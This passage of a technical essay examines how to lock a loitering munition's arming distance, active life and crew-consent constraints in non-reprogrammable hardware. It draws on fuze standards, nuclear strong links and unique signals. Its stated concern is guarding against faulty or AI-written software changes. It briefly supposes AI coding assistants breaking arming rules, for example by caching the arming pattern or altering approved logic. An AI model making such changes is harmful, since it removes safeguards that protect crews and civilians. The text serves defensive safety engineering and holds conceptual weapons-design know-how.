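permitted area = outer limit ∩ mission boundary

(The symbol ∩ means the overlap of two areas.) A faulty mission file, whether an officer or an AI wrote it, can then shrink the permitted area or move it within the outer limit, but can't extend it past that limit. At the other extreme, bad data can leave no overlap, and the munition then never arms.

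The same arrangement works for time. The 60-minute life is the outer limit, and the crew can set any shorter one:

active life = min(60 minutes, mission setting)

A time limit also limits distance, without relying on satellite navigation. At 30 meters per second, the munition can cover at most 108 kilometers in an hour of still air, or 144 kilometers with a steady tailwind of 10 meters per second. If the crew sets the limit to 20 minutes, those distances fall to 36 and 48 kilometers. Spoofing can't lengthen them, provided that the motor and airframe can't go much faster than the designers assumed. If the crew launches 60 kilometers from a border with a 20-minute setting, keeping the munition from reaching the border depends only on the clock and on the crew having chosen the right setting. For a drone that flies 1,000 kilometers, the same method gives a circle too large to protect neighboring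 countries.

An outer limit set in map coordinates is harder to get right for the munition's whole service life. A tight limit becomes wrong as soon as the army deploys to another region or sells the munition to an ally. A loose limit, such as "anywhere except the owner's own territory," will probably stay right for longer, but it prevents use on training ranges at home and doesn't protect civilians abroad. I expect most programs to choose a loose limit.

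### Limits that policy and owners removed

The war in Ukraine shows how quickly a geographic limit can become outdated. In December 2022, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the United States had altered the HIMARS rocket launchers it sent to Ukraine so that they could not fire ATACMS, a ballistic missile with a range of up to 300 kilometers. Washington feared that Ukraine would use the missiles to strike deep inside Russia. Trevithick (2022), in *Ukrainian HIMARS Can’t Fire Long Range ATACMS Missiles*, considered reduced software or a small physical change as possible methods. A physical block would have been awkward because the ATACMS launch pod has the same dimensions as the pods for the shorter-range rockets. Trevithick also speculated about a geofence (a software boundary based on position) that rejects target coordinates in Russia. The Pentagon declined to discuss the launchers'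 configuration, and Task & Purpose reported that officials would not say whether such a modification was technically possible.

Less than eleven months later, Ukraine fired ATACMS in battle, according to Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine uses ATACMS for first time in strikes on Russian forces*. A US official told NPR (2024) that Ukraine fired seven at a weapons depot in Russia's Bryansk region in November 2024. The reported modification was supposed to prevent that kind of strike. These events show that a limit based on foreign policy may last less time than a munition spends in storage, though the reports don't establish how the launchers were altered or whether anyone had to reverse the change. If the modification had been irreversible, the United States would have had to replace parts or launchers to carry out its new policy.

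DJI, a Chinese manufacturer of civilian drones, introduced geofencing in 2013 as a voluntary safety feature that kept its drones away from places such as airports and prisons. In January 2025, it announced an update for the United States that replaced its own map data with official data and turned the no-fly zones into warnings (DJI, 2025). To install it, operators only had to connect their app to the internet and tap a button. DJI had good reasons for the change, including clearer regulations and the principle that operators bear final responsibility. Anti-tamper hardware would not have stopped the update, because it was legitimate.

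The update also ended a defensive use of geofencing. According to RNTF's *DJI removes drone geofencing in U.S. endangering us all* (2025), defenders had long protected people and places by spoofing the location signal so that a drone's receiver placed it at an airport. The geofence, working as designed, then responded to the false position.

Owners were removing the flight limits on DJI drones years before DJI did. DroneLife (2017) described modifications costing about $350, in software or added circuits, that let the drones enter no-fly zones. Russian developers later modified DJI's firmware for the war in Ukraine and called their version "1001". Shakirov's *Hackers Disrupt Russia’s Drone Weaponization Network* reports that it removed the no-fly zones and the height and distance limits, and allowed flight without satellite navigation. Its developers claimed 90,000 modified drones by August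 2024, and the centers that install it claimed 250,000 by the end of May 2025. Nobody can verify these numbers, and some experts have questioned them, but Shakirov considers them plausible. "1001" could not be removed once installed, which made it harder to change than the safety limits it replaced.

DJI never meant its geofence to withstand a determined owner, so its defeat is weak evidence about what locked hardware could do. It is more informative about motive, because the people who removed the limits had physical possession of the drone and wanted it to fly farther. A military that finds its own boundary inconvenient will also have possession and a motive, as well as better engineers.

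### Weapons that can only defend

Some researchers have proposed much more ambitious built-in limits. In 1987, Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for early work on nanotechnology, proposed "active shields," weapons with constraints that limit or prevent their use for attack. Patell and Guest develop the idea as one way for the United States to reassure rivals who fear that advanced AI will give it overwhelming military power, since a weapon that can fire only in response to aggression cannot start a war.

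The proposal for active shields sets three criteria. Rivals must be confident that a weapon is an active shield, which requires verification, protection against tampering by the United States, and some check on replacement weapons without the constraints. Active shields must also make up a large enough part of the arsenal, because a country could otherwise attack with its other weapons. Finally, it must be difficult for either side to deceive the weapon about whether an attack has happened. The owner might fake an attack to unlock its weapons, while an enemy might hide a real one to keep them locked.

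The tampering criterion is unusually similar to the problem of AI-originated changes, because in both cases the hardware has to resist the weapon's lawful owner. The share of the arsenal covered matters much less here, because a fixed arming distance protects the crew next to a munition whatever other weapons the army owns.

Patell and Guest also compare a ban on first strikes with a geofence. The ban requires the weapon to classify events as aggression or not, and each side has a reason to argue for criteria that it secretly knows how to fool. A geofence only requires the weapon to determine its own location, and they expect it to be easier to agree on and relatively robust to deception. Their example is a Minuteman III, a US nuclear missile, that disables itself on entering a particular country's airspace even though its target is within range.

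The comparison is fair, but the Minuteman III is a favorable example. It navigates by high-grade inertial sensors, which no radio signal can spoof, and its flight lasts about half an hour. The loitering munition has a cheap accelerometer and a satellite receiver, and the experience in the Baltic suggests that weapons like it can't reliably determine where they are. Patell and Guest accept that deception remains a problem, but they argue that a constraint can be useful without being a full guarantee if it makes a first strike likely to fail.

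### Recognizing a permitted target

A list of permitted target types fails all three tests. Like a ban on first strikes, it requires the weapon to classify what it sees. "Armored vehicle" is inexact because it could include an armored ambulance or a pickup truck with steel plates welded to its doors. Naming a specific tank, such as the T-72, doesn't solve this, because Russia and Ukraine both operate it. Recognizing any of these vehicles takes a camera and a trained model on the mission computer. The list will also need to change when the enemy brings in new equipment.

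The law makes an exact rule even harder to write, because whether an object is a lawful target depends partly on circumstances the manufacturer cannot know in advance. The mines protocol defines a military objective partly by whether destroying it offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time." A school is normally a civilian object, and the protocol requires forces to presume that it is one when in doubt, but a school that troops are using as a headquarters may be a lawful target until they leave.

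In 2009, the roboticist Ronald Arkin and colleagues described a way to build such rules into a machine. Their "ethical governor" is software that sits between a robot's decision to attack and its weapon, and checks each proposed attack against constraints drawn from the laws of war and the rules of engagement. The weapon fires only if the robot's orders call for the attack and no constraint forbids it. Keeping the rules separate lets people read them without studying the rest of the program. Another advantage is that a governor that can only veto an attack can't cause one by itself.

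Patell and Guest cite a 2020 study by Chavannes and colleagues, which suggested that a governor could help autonomous weapons comply with humanitarian law but found that several technical challenges remained unsolved. Patell and Guest think the main difficulty is translating the constraints into signals that a machine can act on. A governor can correctly apply a rule against striking schools and still allow a strike on one if the perception software has labeled it a warehouse. Locking the governor in hardware wouldn't help, because an AI-written change to the perception software could alter the governor's decisions without changing the governor itself. The governor's rules would also have to change whenever the rules of engagement did.

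US policy treats target recognition as something that will change. The Department of Defense demands rapid reprogramming, including of a weapon's autonomy algorithms, and a substantial change to an approved autonomous weapon's intended targets can trigger a new senior review. Under the directive, an operator can select a particular formation of enemy tanks as a target group, but a model of tank is too general to count as one. If the loitering munition chose its own targets from a list of types, it would therefore count as autonomous, even if the operator had consented to its arming at launch.

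A small part of the target constraint might still be worth fixing. A simple magnetic sensor could block detonation unless a large mass of metal is nearby, which would rule out a person on foot as a target, but a bus would pass the check as well as a tank. The rest of the list has to stay in software that people can update, and reviewing each change is how they protect it. If a bad change gets through, the munition could attack the wrong vehicle, but the fixed constraints will still keep it from doing so next to its own crew, without anyone's consent or after its hour is up.

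## Building a constraint into logic that cannot be reprogrammed

Three of the loitering munition's constraints are good candidates for permanent logic because they need very little of it: the 100-meter arming distance, operator consent at launch and the 60-minute active life. The arming distance takes running totals of speed and distance, and a comparison. The active life needs a counter. If the clock ticks 1,000 times a second, an hour is 3.6 million ticks, which fits in 22 bits (2²² is about 4.2 million). The consent switch needs no stored program.

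Designers could build this logic from springs and weights, or store it in rewritable memory like a phone's. Their choice determines who can change the constraint later and how hard it is to correct a mistake.

### Six places to put the logic

The options below run roughly from most to least permanent. Flash memory stores each bit as trapped electric charge, which the chip can remove and replace.

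| Where the logic sits | What prevents a write | Who could still change it | What a correction costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical parts or discrete circuits (separate components wired together) | There is no stored program to rewrite | Someone who opens the munition and swaps parts | New parts in every munition |
| Custom chip | The logic is the pattern of transistors and wires | Designers or the chip factory before production, then anyone who can swap the chip | A new chip design, months of manufacturing and a swap in every munition |
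| One-time-programmable logic | Programming permanently makes or breaks connections inside the chip | Whoever programs the blank chip, then anyone who can swap it | Newly programmed chips and a swap in every munition |
| Read-only memory that a processor runs | The factory builds the contents into the chip | The same people as for a custom chip | New memory chips and a swap in every munition |
| Flash with a hardware write-protect line | The voltage on one pin blocks write commands | Anyone who can change that voltage | A technician's visit to every munition |
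| Flash with software protection only | A setting inside the chip | Any software with enough privileges | An ordinary update |

*Safety and Arming Device Design Principles* (Fowler, 1999) describes a Navy family of mechanical devices called the Mark Series, which began with a missile device developed in 1957. The Navy put more than 175,000 of them into service without a safety failure. They sense launch acceleration directly, and the same acceleration can supply the energy that moves the device out of its safe position. Software can't imitate that acceleration, because a false signal can't push a weight against a spring.

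Programming permanently changes each connection in one-time-programmable logic, but it may still be possible to program connections that the factory left alone, so the factory must disable the programming circuit too. Fowler also points out that workers program these chips one at a time, so an error may affect a single chip and be very hard to find. Read-only memory made from a factory mask (the stencil that sets the chip's pattern) avoids this problem because every chip comes from one approved layout.

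The contents of mask ROM are as permanent as the logic in a custom chip. Mask ROM is lower in the table because a processor has to run those contents, and the processor also depends on working memory and inputs that change.

A write-protect pin works only if it is wired and configured correctly. If the designer connects it to an output of the mission computer, software controls the protection. On many flash chips, the pin only locks the protection settings, so it protects nothing if the factory never turned them on. If the pin is wired permanently to the protected voltage and the settings are correct, a remote update can't change the memory, but a technician with the right tools still can.

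Suppose the army owns 5,000 of these munitions. If only software settings protect the interlock, one bad update could change it in every munition as fast as the army can distribute the update. If the interlock is in one-time-programmable logic and replacing that part takes an hour, changing all 5,000 takes 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years of one person's work. The army would need the same amount of work to correct its own mistake.

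For this munition, one-time-programmable logic is probably the best choice for the distance and time constraints, with a plain switch for the consent constraint. A custom chip would be slightly harder to tamper with, but only a very large order would justify its design cost.

### What fuze rules already require

Fuze designers were limiting changes to safety logic long before anyone worried about AI-written code. The main US standard is the Department of Defense's MIL-STD-1316, *Fuze Design, Safety Criteria for*, now in revision F (2017). In *Proving Fuze Safety* (Redington, 2024), an Army engineer traces the standard's central idea to the Second World War. Earlier fuzes mostly relied on one safety mechanism, and their warheads were prone to going off by accident. Wartime designs introduced the requirement that a fuze sense two independent environments, such as acceleration and airflow, before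 it arms.

The standard sets maximum failure rates, which Redington lists for munitions launched from a tube:

| Period | Unintended arming | Unintended functioning |
|---|---|---|
| Before launch | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Before leaving the tube | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Before reaching a safe distance | 1 in 1,000 | As low as practical |

A fuze "functions" when it produces an output that can set off the warhead. The arming limits loosen after launch, when the munition is supposed to be preparing to arm. They end once the munition is a safe distance from the people who launched it, so they don't cover the 60-minute life or anyone under the flight path.

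Even the Mark Series record is too small to demonstrate a failure rate of one in a million. With no failures in 175,000 devices, the 95% upper confidence limit on the true rate is about 3 in 175,000, or one in 58,000. Demonstrating one in a million at the same confidence would take about three million devices without a failure. Fuze engineers therefore rely heavily on rules about how to build the device.

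Revision F of MIL-STD-1316 added a paragraph on logic devices. Janow, who then chaired the Army's fuze safety board, described the plan for it in *New Design Safety Requirements of MIL-STD-1316F* (2012). The plan required the logic that controls arming to do nothing else, and an electronic fuze that stores its firing energy to have at least two separate logic devices. It also required a way to drain the firing energy when the fuze's operating life ends, which this munition needs at minute 60.

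The detailed rules for chips are in the Department of Defense's *Technical Manual for the Use of Logic Devices in Safety Features* (2012), known as JOTP-051. Its requirements are the same as those of a March 2011 manual, which *Evolving Requirements for the Use of Logic Devices* (Hughes, 2011) summarizes in 15 points. The most important for this problem is that a logic device used in a safety feature must not be reprogrammable. Its logic also can't be stored in memory that loses its contents when the power goes off. These requirements rule out flash memory protected only by software settings.

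Designers must also use the least complex device that can practically do the job, because complex chips have operating modes that nobody intended or noticed. A full microprocessor would be hard to justify for the munition's arming distance.

If every safety feature uses logic devices, at least two must use dissimilar ones, so that a weakness in one type of chip doesn't disable them all. Where practical, at least one feature should use discrete components. The munition's designers could meet this rule by storing the arming distance in a one-time-programmable chip and building the consent switch from discrete components.

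JOTP-051 also closes some write paths that a designer might overlook. It requires the builder to disable all programming and testing functions, and any others the chip doesn't need in operation. It also requires every function inside the chip to be disclosed, documented and assessed for safety. This may be the hardest rule for a commercial microcontroller to meet, since manufacturers don't always publish details of their test modes.

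The finished logic must also replicate the documented design. Hughes explains that this rule forbids optimizing or changing an approved design. An AI coding agent that tidied the arming logic after approval would break the rule even if the new version worked perfectly.

JOTP-051 treats the arming delay much like the outer and inner limits on the munition's flight area. The minimum delay should be set in hardware and be as long as is practical. A crew or a mission file can then set a longer delay but not a shorter one.

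### The stricter rules for nuclear weapons

Fuze rules in this family have not covered nuclear weapons, and the previous revision, *MIL-STD-1316E* (1998), explicitly excluded them. For nuclear weapons, the Department of the Air Force has DAFMAN 91-119, which treats programmable chips as software because they are developed in many of the same ways and pose many of the same dangers.

The manual requires that a program be unable to modify its own instructions or those of any other program. Memory permissions help to enforce this. The processor may read and run instructions but not write to them. It may write to variables but not run them, and it may only read constants. If a bug or an intruder writes something harmful into the variables, the processor will not run it as code.

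These permissions protect a program while it runs, but they do much less to stop AI-written changes in the next release, which could set the permissions differently.

For programmable logic, the Air Force's nuclear safety office prefers chips that the builder fuses once. Each time a chip loads its logic, the weapon must check that no accident or malicious act has altered the logic, and permanent fusing satisfies this requirement automatically. Custom chips need a different check, for logic added after the design went to the factory.

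The manual also restricts wear-leveling, a technique that makes flash last longer by moving data within the chip. This reduces confidence in earlier tests because the data is no longer where it was when tested. The manual allows wear-leveling in memory that can affect arming or launch signals only if testers have tried every possible combination of addresses.

### Accidents and adversaries

The conventional fuze rules mainly address accidents. JOTP-051 requires that no "credible environment" be able to alter a safety device. Fowler's examples are temperature, humidity, electromagnetic effects and line voltages, and they don't include deliberate attempts to make the weapon unsafe. Revision F of MIL-STD-1316 mentions cybersecurity, but only as advisory guidance.

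DAFMAN 91-119 takes adversaries more seriously. For example, developers must obtain compilers in a way that prevents anyone from deliberately inserting malicious code. One accepted method is to buy them without the seller knowing they are for a nuclear weapon.

The fuze rules still stop many deliberate changes, because a chip that resists accidental reprogramming often resists intentional reprogramming too. Northrop Grumman's *Electronic Fuzes Advance Modern Weapon Systems* claims that the company's own products aren't vulnerable to external programming interfaces because nobody can reprogram them. This is a manufacturer's claim, and it covers only one type of attack.

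*Joint Standardization Board Fuze / Initiation Systems* (Ostar-Exel and Picinic, 2026) reports that work has started on revision G of MIL-STD-1316 and that JOTP-051 is being revised. It lists AI and new logic devices among the technologies affecting the standards. New guidance, JOTP-057, will cover remotely controlled fuzes for armed drones. The revisions would be a good opportunity to explicitly require protection against deliberate changes and changes that originate from AI.

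### Flash gets into fuzes

The ban on erasable memory has already weakened, for reasons unrelated to AI. *The DoD Fuze Engineering Standardization Working Group's (FESWG) Technical Manual* (Hughes, 2007) presented a version of the rules that allowed no volatile or erasable memory in a safety feature. By 2011, the rules still gave preference to chips with a fixed structure but allowed charge-storing memory if nobody could reprogram it and the fuze checked its contents before use.

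Fuze safety boards had approved only fusible logic chips and one-time-programmable microcontrollers before the market drove this change. Hubal's *Use of PLD's in Fuze Safety Critical Circuits* explained that flash-type chips were rapidly replacing fusible ones, and that some newer, lower-power parts came only in the flash type.

The boards mainly worried that charge might leak away over 20 years or more in storage and make the program behave unpredictably. Sandia National Laboratories heated sample chips to 150°C for 3,000 hours, and one of them for 8,000. No memory cells failed, but Hubal still wanted more tests.

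Hubal's own safeguard checks the chip's memory when the fuze powers up. The chip calculates a 16-bit number from its memory contents and sends it to a separate circuit, which compares it with a fixed value. In one Army munition design, the circuit cuts the chip's power if the numbers don't match. For a small program, the calculation takes about 30 milliseconds. A 16-bit number has 65,536 possible values, so random damage has roughly a one in 65,536 chance of going unnoticed.

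The check detects decay well but deliberate changes poorly. The chip under test does the calculation, so a program could be written to report the expected number whatever the memory contained. An update made without intent to deceive could also pass, because its developers would adjust the calculation to match. A separate requirement to disable reprogramming "robustly" protects against updates, and safety reviewers have to decide what counts as robust.

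In *Digital Device Architecture and the Safe Use of Flash Devices in Munitions*, Katz, Flowers and Bergevin (2017) reported that munition fuzes were already using flash, and they expected its use to grow. To get permanent logic, a program may therefore have to pay more for older parts, or buy enough at the start for the munition's whole production run.

### Multiplying small probabilities

Because nobody can test millions of fuzes, designers try to reach one in a million by combining features. Fowler explains that if a device has two independent safety features, each needs a failure rate of only one in 1,000, which engineers can realistically demonstrate:

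0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001

As with the mines' self-destruct mechanism and its backup, this works only if the features fail independently. Suppose that 1% of each feature's failures come from a cause that disables both. The probability that this shared cause defeats the interlock is then 0.01 × 0.001, or 10 in a million. The probability that both features fail separately is (0.99 × 0.001)², or about 0.98 in a million. The total is about 11 in a million, 11 times the limit.

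Almost all of that risk comes from the shared cause, so adding a third feature with the same weakness would still leave about 10 failures in a million. Making both original features ten times as reliable would cut the total to about one in a million, if the shared portion stayed at 1%.

Shared causes can be easy to miss. Fowler describes a device that appears to sense separate events but represents each one as a steady voltage, so a single stray 28-volt signal could make it react as if two of them had happened. In the loitering munition, the arming distance and the active life might both depend on one crystal clock. Where an error could cause early arming, JOTP-051 calls for either independent timers based on dissimilar technology or a check of the clocks against an event whose timing is known.

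An AI could also be a shared cause of failure. If the same model wrote the logic for both features, both might implement the requirement wrongly in the same way, and putting them on different chips wouldn't help. None of Hughes's 15 requirements calls for different authors. A program office could add that requirement cheaply, for instance by having a person write one feature without AI help.

Redington cites guidance from the Army's fuze safety board that software and microprocessor logic introduce failure probabilities on the order of 100%. Analysts can then stop studying the software and check whether the remaining hardware meets the limit alone. For the munition, this means assuming that the mission computer will always send an arming request at the worst possible moment. This is a sensible approach because nobody has to estimate how often AI-written code goes wrong. But a safety processor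 that ran a program on a microprocessor would be treated the same way and add almost nothing to the calculated safety, which is another good reason to use plain logic.

This arithmetic doesn't give the chance that a deliberate adversary will succeed, because the one-in-a-million figure applies to features that fail at random, and an adversary chooses what fails. An adversary who can reach both features and has a tool that reprograms one may well be able to reprogram the other, which makes the adversary a shared cause of failure. If the tool works every time on both features, both will fail every time, however reliable they were in tests.

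The calculated failure rate also leaves out design errors. If the approved logic contains a wrong threshold, all 5,000 munitions have it. The rate would still be one in a million, because it covers only broken parts and every part would be working as designed.

A reviewer can list the access someone would need to change each of the two features, rather than estimate a probability. The reviewer can then look for anything that gives access to both, such as a shared signing key, maintenance tool or design file. One-time-programmable logic shortens the list considerably because no one can change it remotely.

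### Flaws that nobody can patch

The main objection to permanent logic is that it makes errors permanent too. In September 2019, a security researcher known as axi0mX published checkm8, an exploit for a flaw in the boot ROM of every iPhone model from the 4S to the X. Boot ROM is read-only memory that holds the first code a device runs, and it serves as the phone's root of trust. Newer chips don't have the flaw, but Apple couldn't correct it in the older phones with an update because the code is part of the chip.

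The damage was limited because an attacker had to connect a cable to the phone, and restarting the phone removed the attacker's control. The permanent memory worked as intended, and its contents never changed. But a flaw in the code that handled USB connections let attackers take control through the phone's inputs. A malformed arming request from the mission computer could exploit a permanent program in the same way.

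An interlock can avoid much of this risk by being far simpler than a boot ROM. The munition's distance and time limits need 86 bits of changing data (two 32-bit totals and a 22-bit counter), plus a few more to record whether launch has happened. Enforcing these limits doesn't require interpreting complicated messages. Logic this small could also realistically be proved correct mathematically, which would be much harder for a program that handles USB.

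Proof can't show that the requirement was right, though. If the warhead's fragments turn out to travel 150 meters, flawless logic will still allow arming at 100. Because the limit has two levels, the army can set a 150-meter distance in the mission file while it prepares a permanent correction. It can also order crews to stand farther from the tube. Both measures are weaker than hardware but available immediately. If the hardware limit were too long, no setting could shorten it, and the munition might be useless against nearby targets. When designers are unsure, they should therefore choose the shortest distance they are confident is safe and let the mission file add to it.

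Some errors can't be fixed by changing settings, so the munition needs a replaceable safety module. Fowler argues for keeping the safe-and-arm device separate from the rest of the weapon, partly because other functions would draw attention and money away from safety. A separate device is also easier to replace. If the module plugs in, a depot can correct a bad interlock without scrapping the airframe or warhead, and the corrected module can be just as permanent as the old one. Replacing the module is still a way to change the interlock, but it requires a person to handle every munition.

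Modules could also help a program move faster. Ostar-Exel and Picinic cite a July 2025 order that gives weapons boards 30 days to respond to requests to arm small drones, and they describe growing demand for payloads that fit many types of drone. A board could review one small, permanent module thoroughly and approve it for several airframes, checking for each one that the launch conditions suit the module's sensors. Developers could keep updating the mission computer as often as they liked without resubmitting the interlock logic for review.

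## Separating the interlock from the mission computer

A permanent safety module protects the crew only if the warhead can't fire without it. If the mission computer can reach the detonator by another path, the munition is dangerous no matter how good the module's logic is.

### Three properties of a reference monitor

Computer security has had a standard for this kind of component since the 1970s. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, described a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data and blocks those that break the rules. The monitor must be tamper-proof, always invoked, and small enough to be completely analyzed and tested. A US government security control, reproduced in CSF Tools' *AC-25*, still requires these three properties. Anderson was writing about computer systems, but the definition in *general reference monitor concept*,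 from the US standards agency NIST, covers any mechanism that enforces a constraint, including a safety interlock.

For the loitering munition, "always invoked" means that no route from the battery to the detonator bypasses the interlock. A factory test connector that charges the firing circuit directly would break this rule, even if nobody uses it after production. Reviewers can check this on a circuit diagram by tracing every wire that could carry energy to the detonator.

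An interlock chip that nobody can reprogram still isn't tamper-proof if the mission computer can reset it, cut its power or supply it with a false time. Any of these could make the chip's output wrong without changing its stored logic.

The interlock also has to be small because reviewers can't confirm the other two properties in something they don't fully understand. Even the munition's 86 bits of changing data have about 7.7 × 10²⁵ possible combinations, which would take about 2.5 billion years to test at a billion per second. Testing therefore has to be combined with mathematical proof, which is possible because the logic is so simple.

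### Controlling the energy

There are two ways to connect a safety processor to a warhead. In an advisory design, the processor sends an "OK to arm" signal to the mission computer, which then closes the firing circuit. This requires fewer parts because the mission computer already manages the munition's power. But the mission software has to check for the signal, and a one-line change could remove that check. The interlock would then no longer be always invoked, even though the interlock itself was unchanged.

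The alternative is to send the firing energy itself through switches that only the interlock controls. No message from the mission computer then carries enough energy to set off the detonator.

Suppose the munition has two switches in series between its battery and its firing capacitor, which stores the pulse for the detonator. The one-time-programmable chip controls one switch, and the crew's consent circuit controls the other. A single wire from the mission computer to the chip has two states, "arming requested" and "not requested." The capacitor charges only if four things are true:

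armed = consent given AND distance reached AND time remaining AND arming requested

Because the four conditions are joined by AND, the mission computer can prevent arming by withholding its request, but its request can't cause arming unless the other three are met.

Suppose that a faulty AI-written update makes the mission computer request arming from the moment it powers up and repeatedly send the firing signal, the signal that releases the capacitor's energy into the detonator. The crew gives consent and launches the munition, which accelerates at 50 meters per second squared for two seconds.

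In a sound design, the chip has its own clock. A cheaper design omits it, and the chip counts ticks from the mission computer's clock, which the faulty update happens to run at double speed.

| Moment | Chip with its own clock | Chip using the mission computer's clock |
|---|---|---|
| In the tube | The request arrives, but the distance is zero and the capacitor stays empty | The same |
| 1 second after launch, 25 meters away | The chip calculates 25 meters and keeps its switch open | The chip calculates 100 meters and closes its switch, and the warhead detonates near the crew |
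| 2 seconds after launch, 100 meters away | The chip calculates 100 meters and closes its switch, and the warhead detonates at the minimum distance | The warhead has already detonated |

The error is large because calculated distance grows with the square of time. After one real second, the chip has counted two seconds' worth of ticks, so it calculates ½ × 50 × 2² = 100 meters. If the clock ran at half speed, the 60-minute active life would last two hours. A reviewer could easily miss the shared wire because it carries no data and can't change the chip's program.

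Even with the interlock separated, the result here is poor. The crew is unhurt, but the munition has exploded 100 meters away, where it would endanger anyone nearby. With a different fault, it might have flown on and struck the wrong vehicle 20 minutes later. Separation guarantees the arming constraints but nothing else about the mission computer's behavior. The mission computer can also make the munition useless by never requesting arming, though that doesn't endanger the crew.

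### How nuclear weapons block the firing energy

Nuclear weapon designers learned to control energy this way after a series of accidents. Weaver's *One in a Million, Given the Accident* describes a B-52 bomber that broke apart over Goldsboro, North Carolina, in January 1961 while carrying two nuclear bombs. One bomb's parachute opened, and the breakup and fall damaged or activated three of its four safety mechanisms. The fourth, a simple low-voltage switch, was still set to "safe" and kept the firing signal from reaching the explosives.

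Many switches of that type used a small motor that ran on 28 volts from the aircraft, so a loose wire carrying that voltage could run the motor without any action by the crew. Sensors that detected a fall didn't solve the problem, because a bomb that drops out of a broken aircraft falls much like one released on purpose.

Engineers at Sandia National Laboratories, which develops the arming and safety systems of US nuclear weapons, tested how parts behaved in fires and crashes. They found that circuit boards could melt and connect the wrong wires. Since nobody could predict what every damaged part would do, the engineers designed a small region of the weapon to stay safe whatever happened around it.

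*The History of Nuclear Weapon Safety Devices*, by Plummer and Greenwood, describes a barrier that surrounds the parts needed for a nuclear detonation and keeps out energy. A strong link, a rugged mechanical device built into the barrier, lets energy through only after receiving a particular signal. Some strong links close electrical contacts. Another type moves magnetic pieces between the two halves of a transformer, because energy can't cross the gap without them. Weapons also contain weak links, such as a capacitor that melts in a fire and disables the weapon before the strong link can fail.

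Most weapons with strong links have two in series, each with its own signal, and designers try to use two different mechanisms so that one cause can't defeat both. They have to meet a 1968 standard that the chance of an accident causing a nuclear detonation before the weapon receives its arming signal must be no more than one in a million.

Hardware of this quality may be too expensive for a small munition. Sandia Lab News (2013) describes workers assembling tiny weapon parts by hand, sometimes with a microscope and tweezers. But the same principle can work in the loitering munition with cheaper parts, because its two switches also sit in the path of the energy.

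### A signal that accidents are unlikely to imitate

The signal that opens a strong link is called a unique signal. *The Unique Signal Concept for Detonation Safety in Nuclear Weapons* (Spray and Cooper, 1993) compares it to a maze in which a traveler can't turn back. The signal is usually a pattern of 24 steps, or "events," each of type A or type B. Steel teeth inside the strong link typically represent the correct pattern. In most strong links, one wrong event locks the device in a safe condition.

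If a damaged circuit produced A and B at random with equal probability, the chance of it producing the right sequence of 24 events would be 1 in 2²⁴, or about 1 in 16.8 million. But damaged equipment often isn't random. A circuit might produce mostly A's, or a loose live wire might swing between two contacts and produce A, B, A, B. Designers therefore look for a pattern that remains unlikely even when the source has the worst possible bias.

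| Pattern of 24 events | Worst source considered | Chance of producing the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 23 A's, then one B | Produces A 23 times out of 24 | About 1 in 64 |
| A and B in strict alternation | Always switches to the other type | Certain, if it starts with A |
| Equal numbers of A and B, with the pairs AA, AB, BA and BB as equal as possible | Bias matched to the pattern's pairs | About 1 in 8 million |

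The first figure is (23/24)²³ × 1/24. The last is the product of the chances of each successive pair. Spray and Cooper caution that it isn't an absolute measure, because real accidents can involve more complicated biases.

The unique signal's pattern is usually fixed and unclassified, whereas a permissive action link depends on a code that unauthorized people don't have. In a companion manual on weapon design, the Department of the Air Force (2023) lists separate standards for preventing inadvertent arming and deliberate unauthorized arming. The unique signal mainly serves the first. It gives almost no protection against someone who knows the pattern and can send it, and an AI with access to the design files would know the pattern.

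For that reason, it matters a great deal where the pattern is stored. If a computer between the operator and the strong link holds a copy, an accident only has to make the computer send that copy, rather than produce 24 correct events. Spray and Cooper want every device along the route to handle one event at a time and store nothing about the pattern. They would keep the pattern in a separate part, such as a memory key, that the operator plugs in when the weapon is to be used.

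They give an example of how convenience can undermine this. One strong link used a pattern of 47 events, which allows about 141 trillion possible sequences. To spare operators from typing all 47, designers let them press eight keys, which software expanded into the full pattern. Eight keystrokes with 16 possible keys give only about 4.3 billion combinations, fewer by a factor of 32,768. The software also stopped most wrong sequences from reaching the strong link, which they would have locked.

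The Department of the Air Force's nuclear software manual restricts code in similar ways. Source code and configuration files must not contain the arming pattern in a directly usable form. Software may assemble the pattern only after an operator acts, and must overwrite its copy after sending it. It may not try to repair a damaged pattern, except through standard mathematical error correction.

An AI coding assistant could easily break these rules while trying to help. Saving a value for later or repairing a damaged message is good practice in most software, and an assistant asked to make arming more reliable might do both. The rules give reviewers specific violations to look for, but they work only if someone finds the violation, because the hardware doesn't block an update that contains one. To stop a deliberate change, the munition needs a consent wire that the mission computer cannot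 drive.

Spray and Cooper also offer a test that works well for conventional weapons. They ask which parts along the route would have to change if the pattern changed, because any such part contains some knowledge of the pattern. The munition's designers could ask what would have to change if the army replaced the 100-meter safety module with a 150-meter one. If the new module wouldn't enforce its distance until someone also edited the mission software, part of the interlock is in the mission software.

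### Updating everything except the interlock

Attachment 2 of the same manual, which the Air Force added in August 2022, addresses a problem very similar to the munition's. Developers of nuclear weapon systems also want continuous delivery, which means releasing software often and largely automatically, without certifying each release separately. The attachment forbids this for nuclear critical software, meaning software that could affect the signals that ready a weapon for use or could block a command to make it safe. It allows continuous delivery for other software on the weapon system if the design keeps that software separate from the nuclear critical software.

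The ban exists because continuous delivery relies on the developer's own tests, while nuclear certification requires checks by an independent organization. The manual also prohibits certifying critical components one at a time, because components that are safe on their own may be unsafe when combined.

Most of the attachment's rules would suit a conventional munition that needs targeting data, but the rule on inputs causes trouble.

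| Rule in Attachment 2 | Can the munition adopt it? |
|---|---|
| No continuous delivery of critical software | Yes for the interlock, but not for targeting software that needs frequent updates |
| Separate processors, or separation by the operating system | Yes, with a separate chip |
| No data or commands from continuously delivered software | Not if the mission computer requests arming or supplies targeting data |
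| Status goes out one way, without being requested | Yes |
| Encryption of critical signals that pass through other software | Yes for consent by radio, and unnecessary for a switch on the tube |
| Automatic safety tests on every release | Yes |

The manual accepts an operating system that confines each program to its own area of memory. This kind of separation held when a red team attacked a helicopter's computer in a trial by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. But the manual warns that running programs on separate cores of one processor isn't enough by itself, because the cores generally share memory. A separate chip is easier to check, and it would be cheap because the munition's interlock is small.

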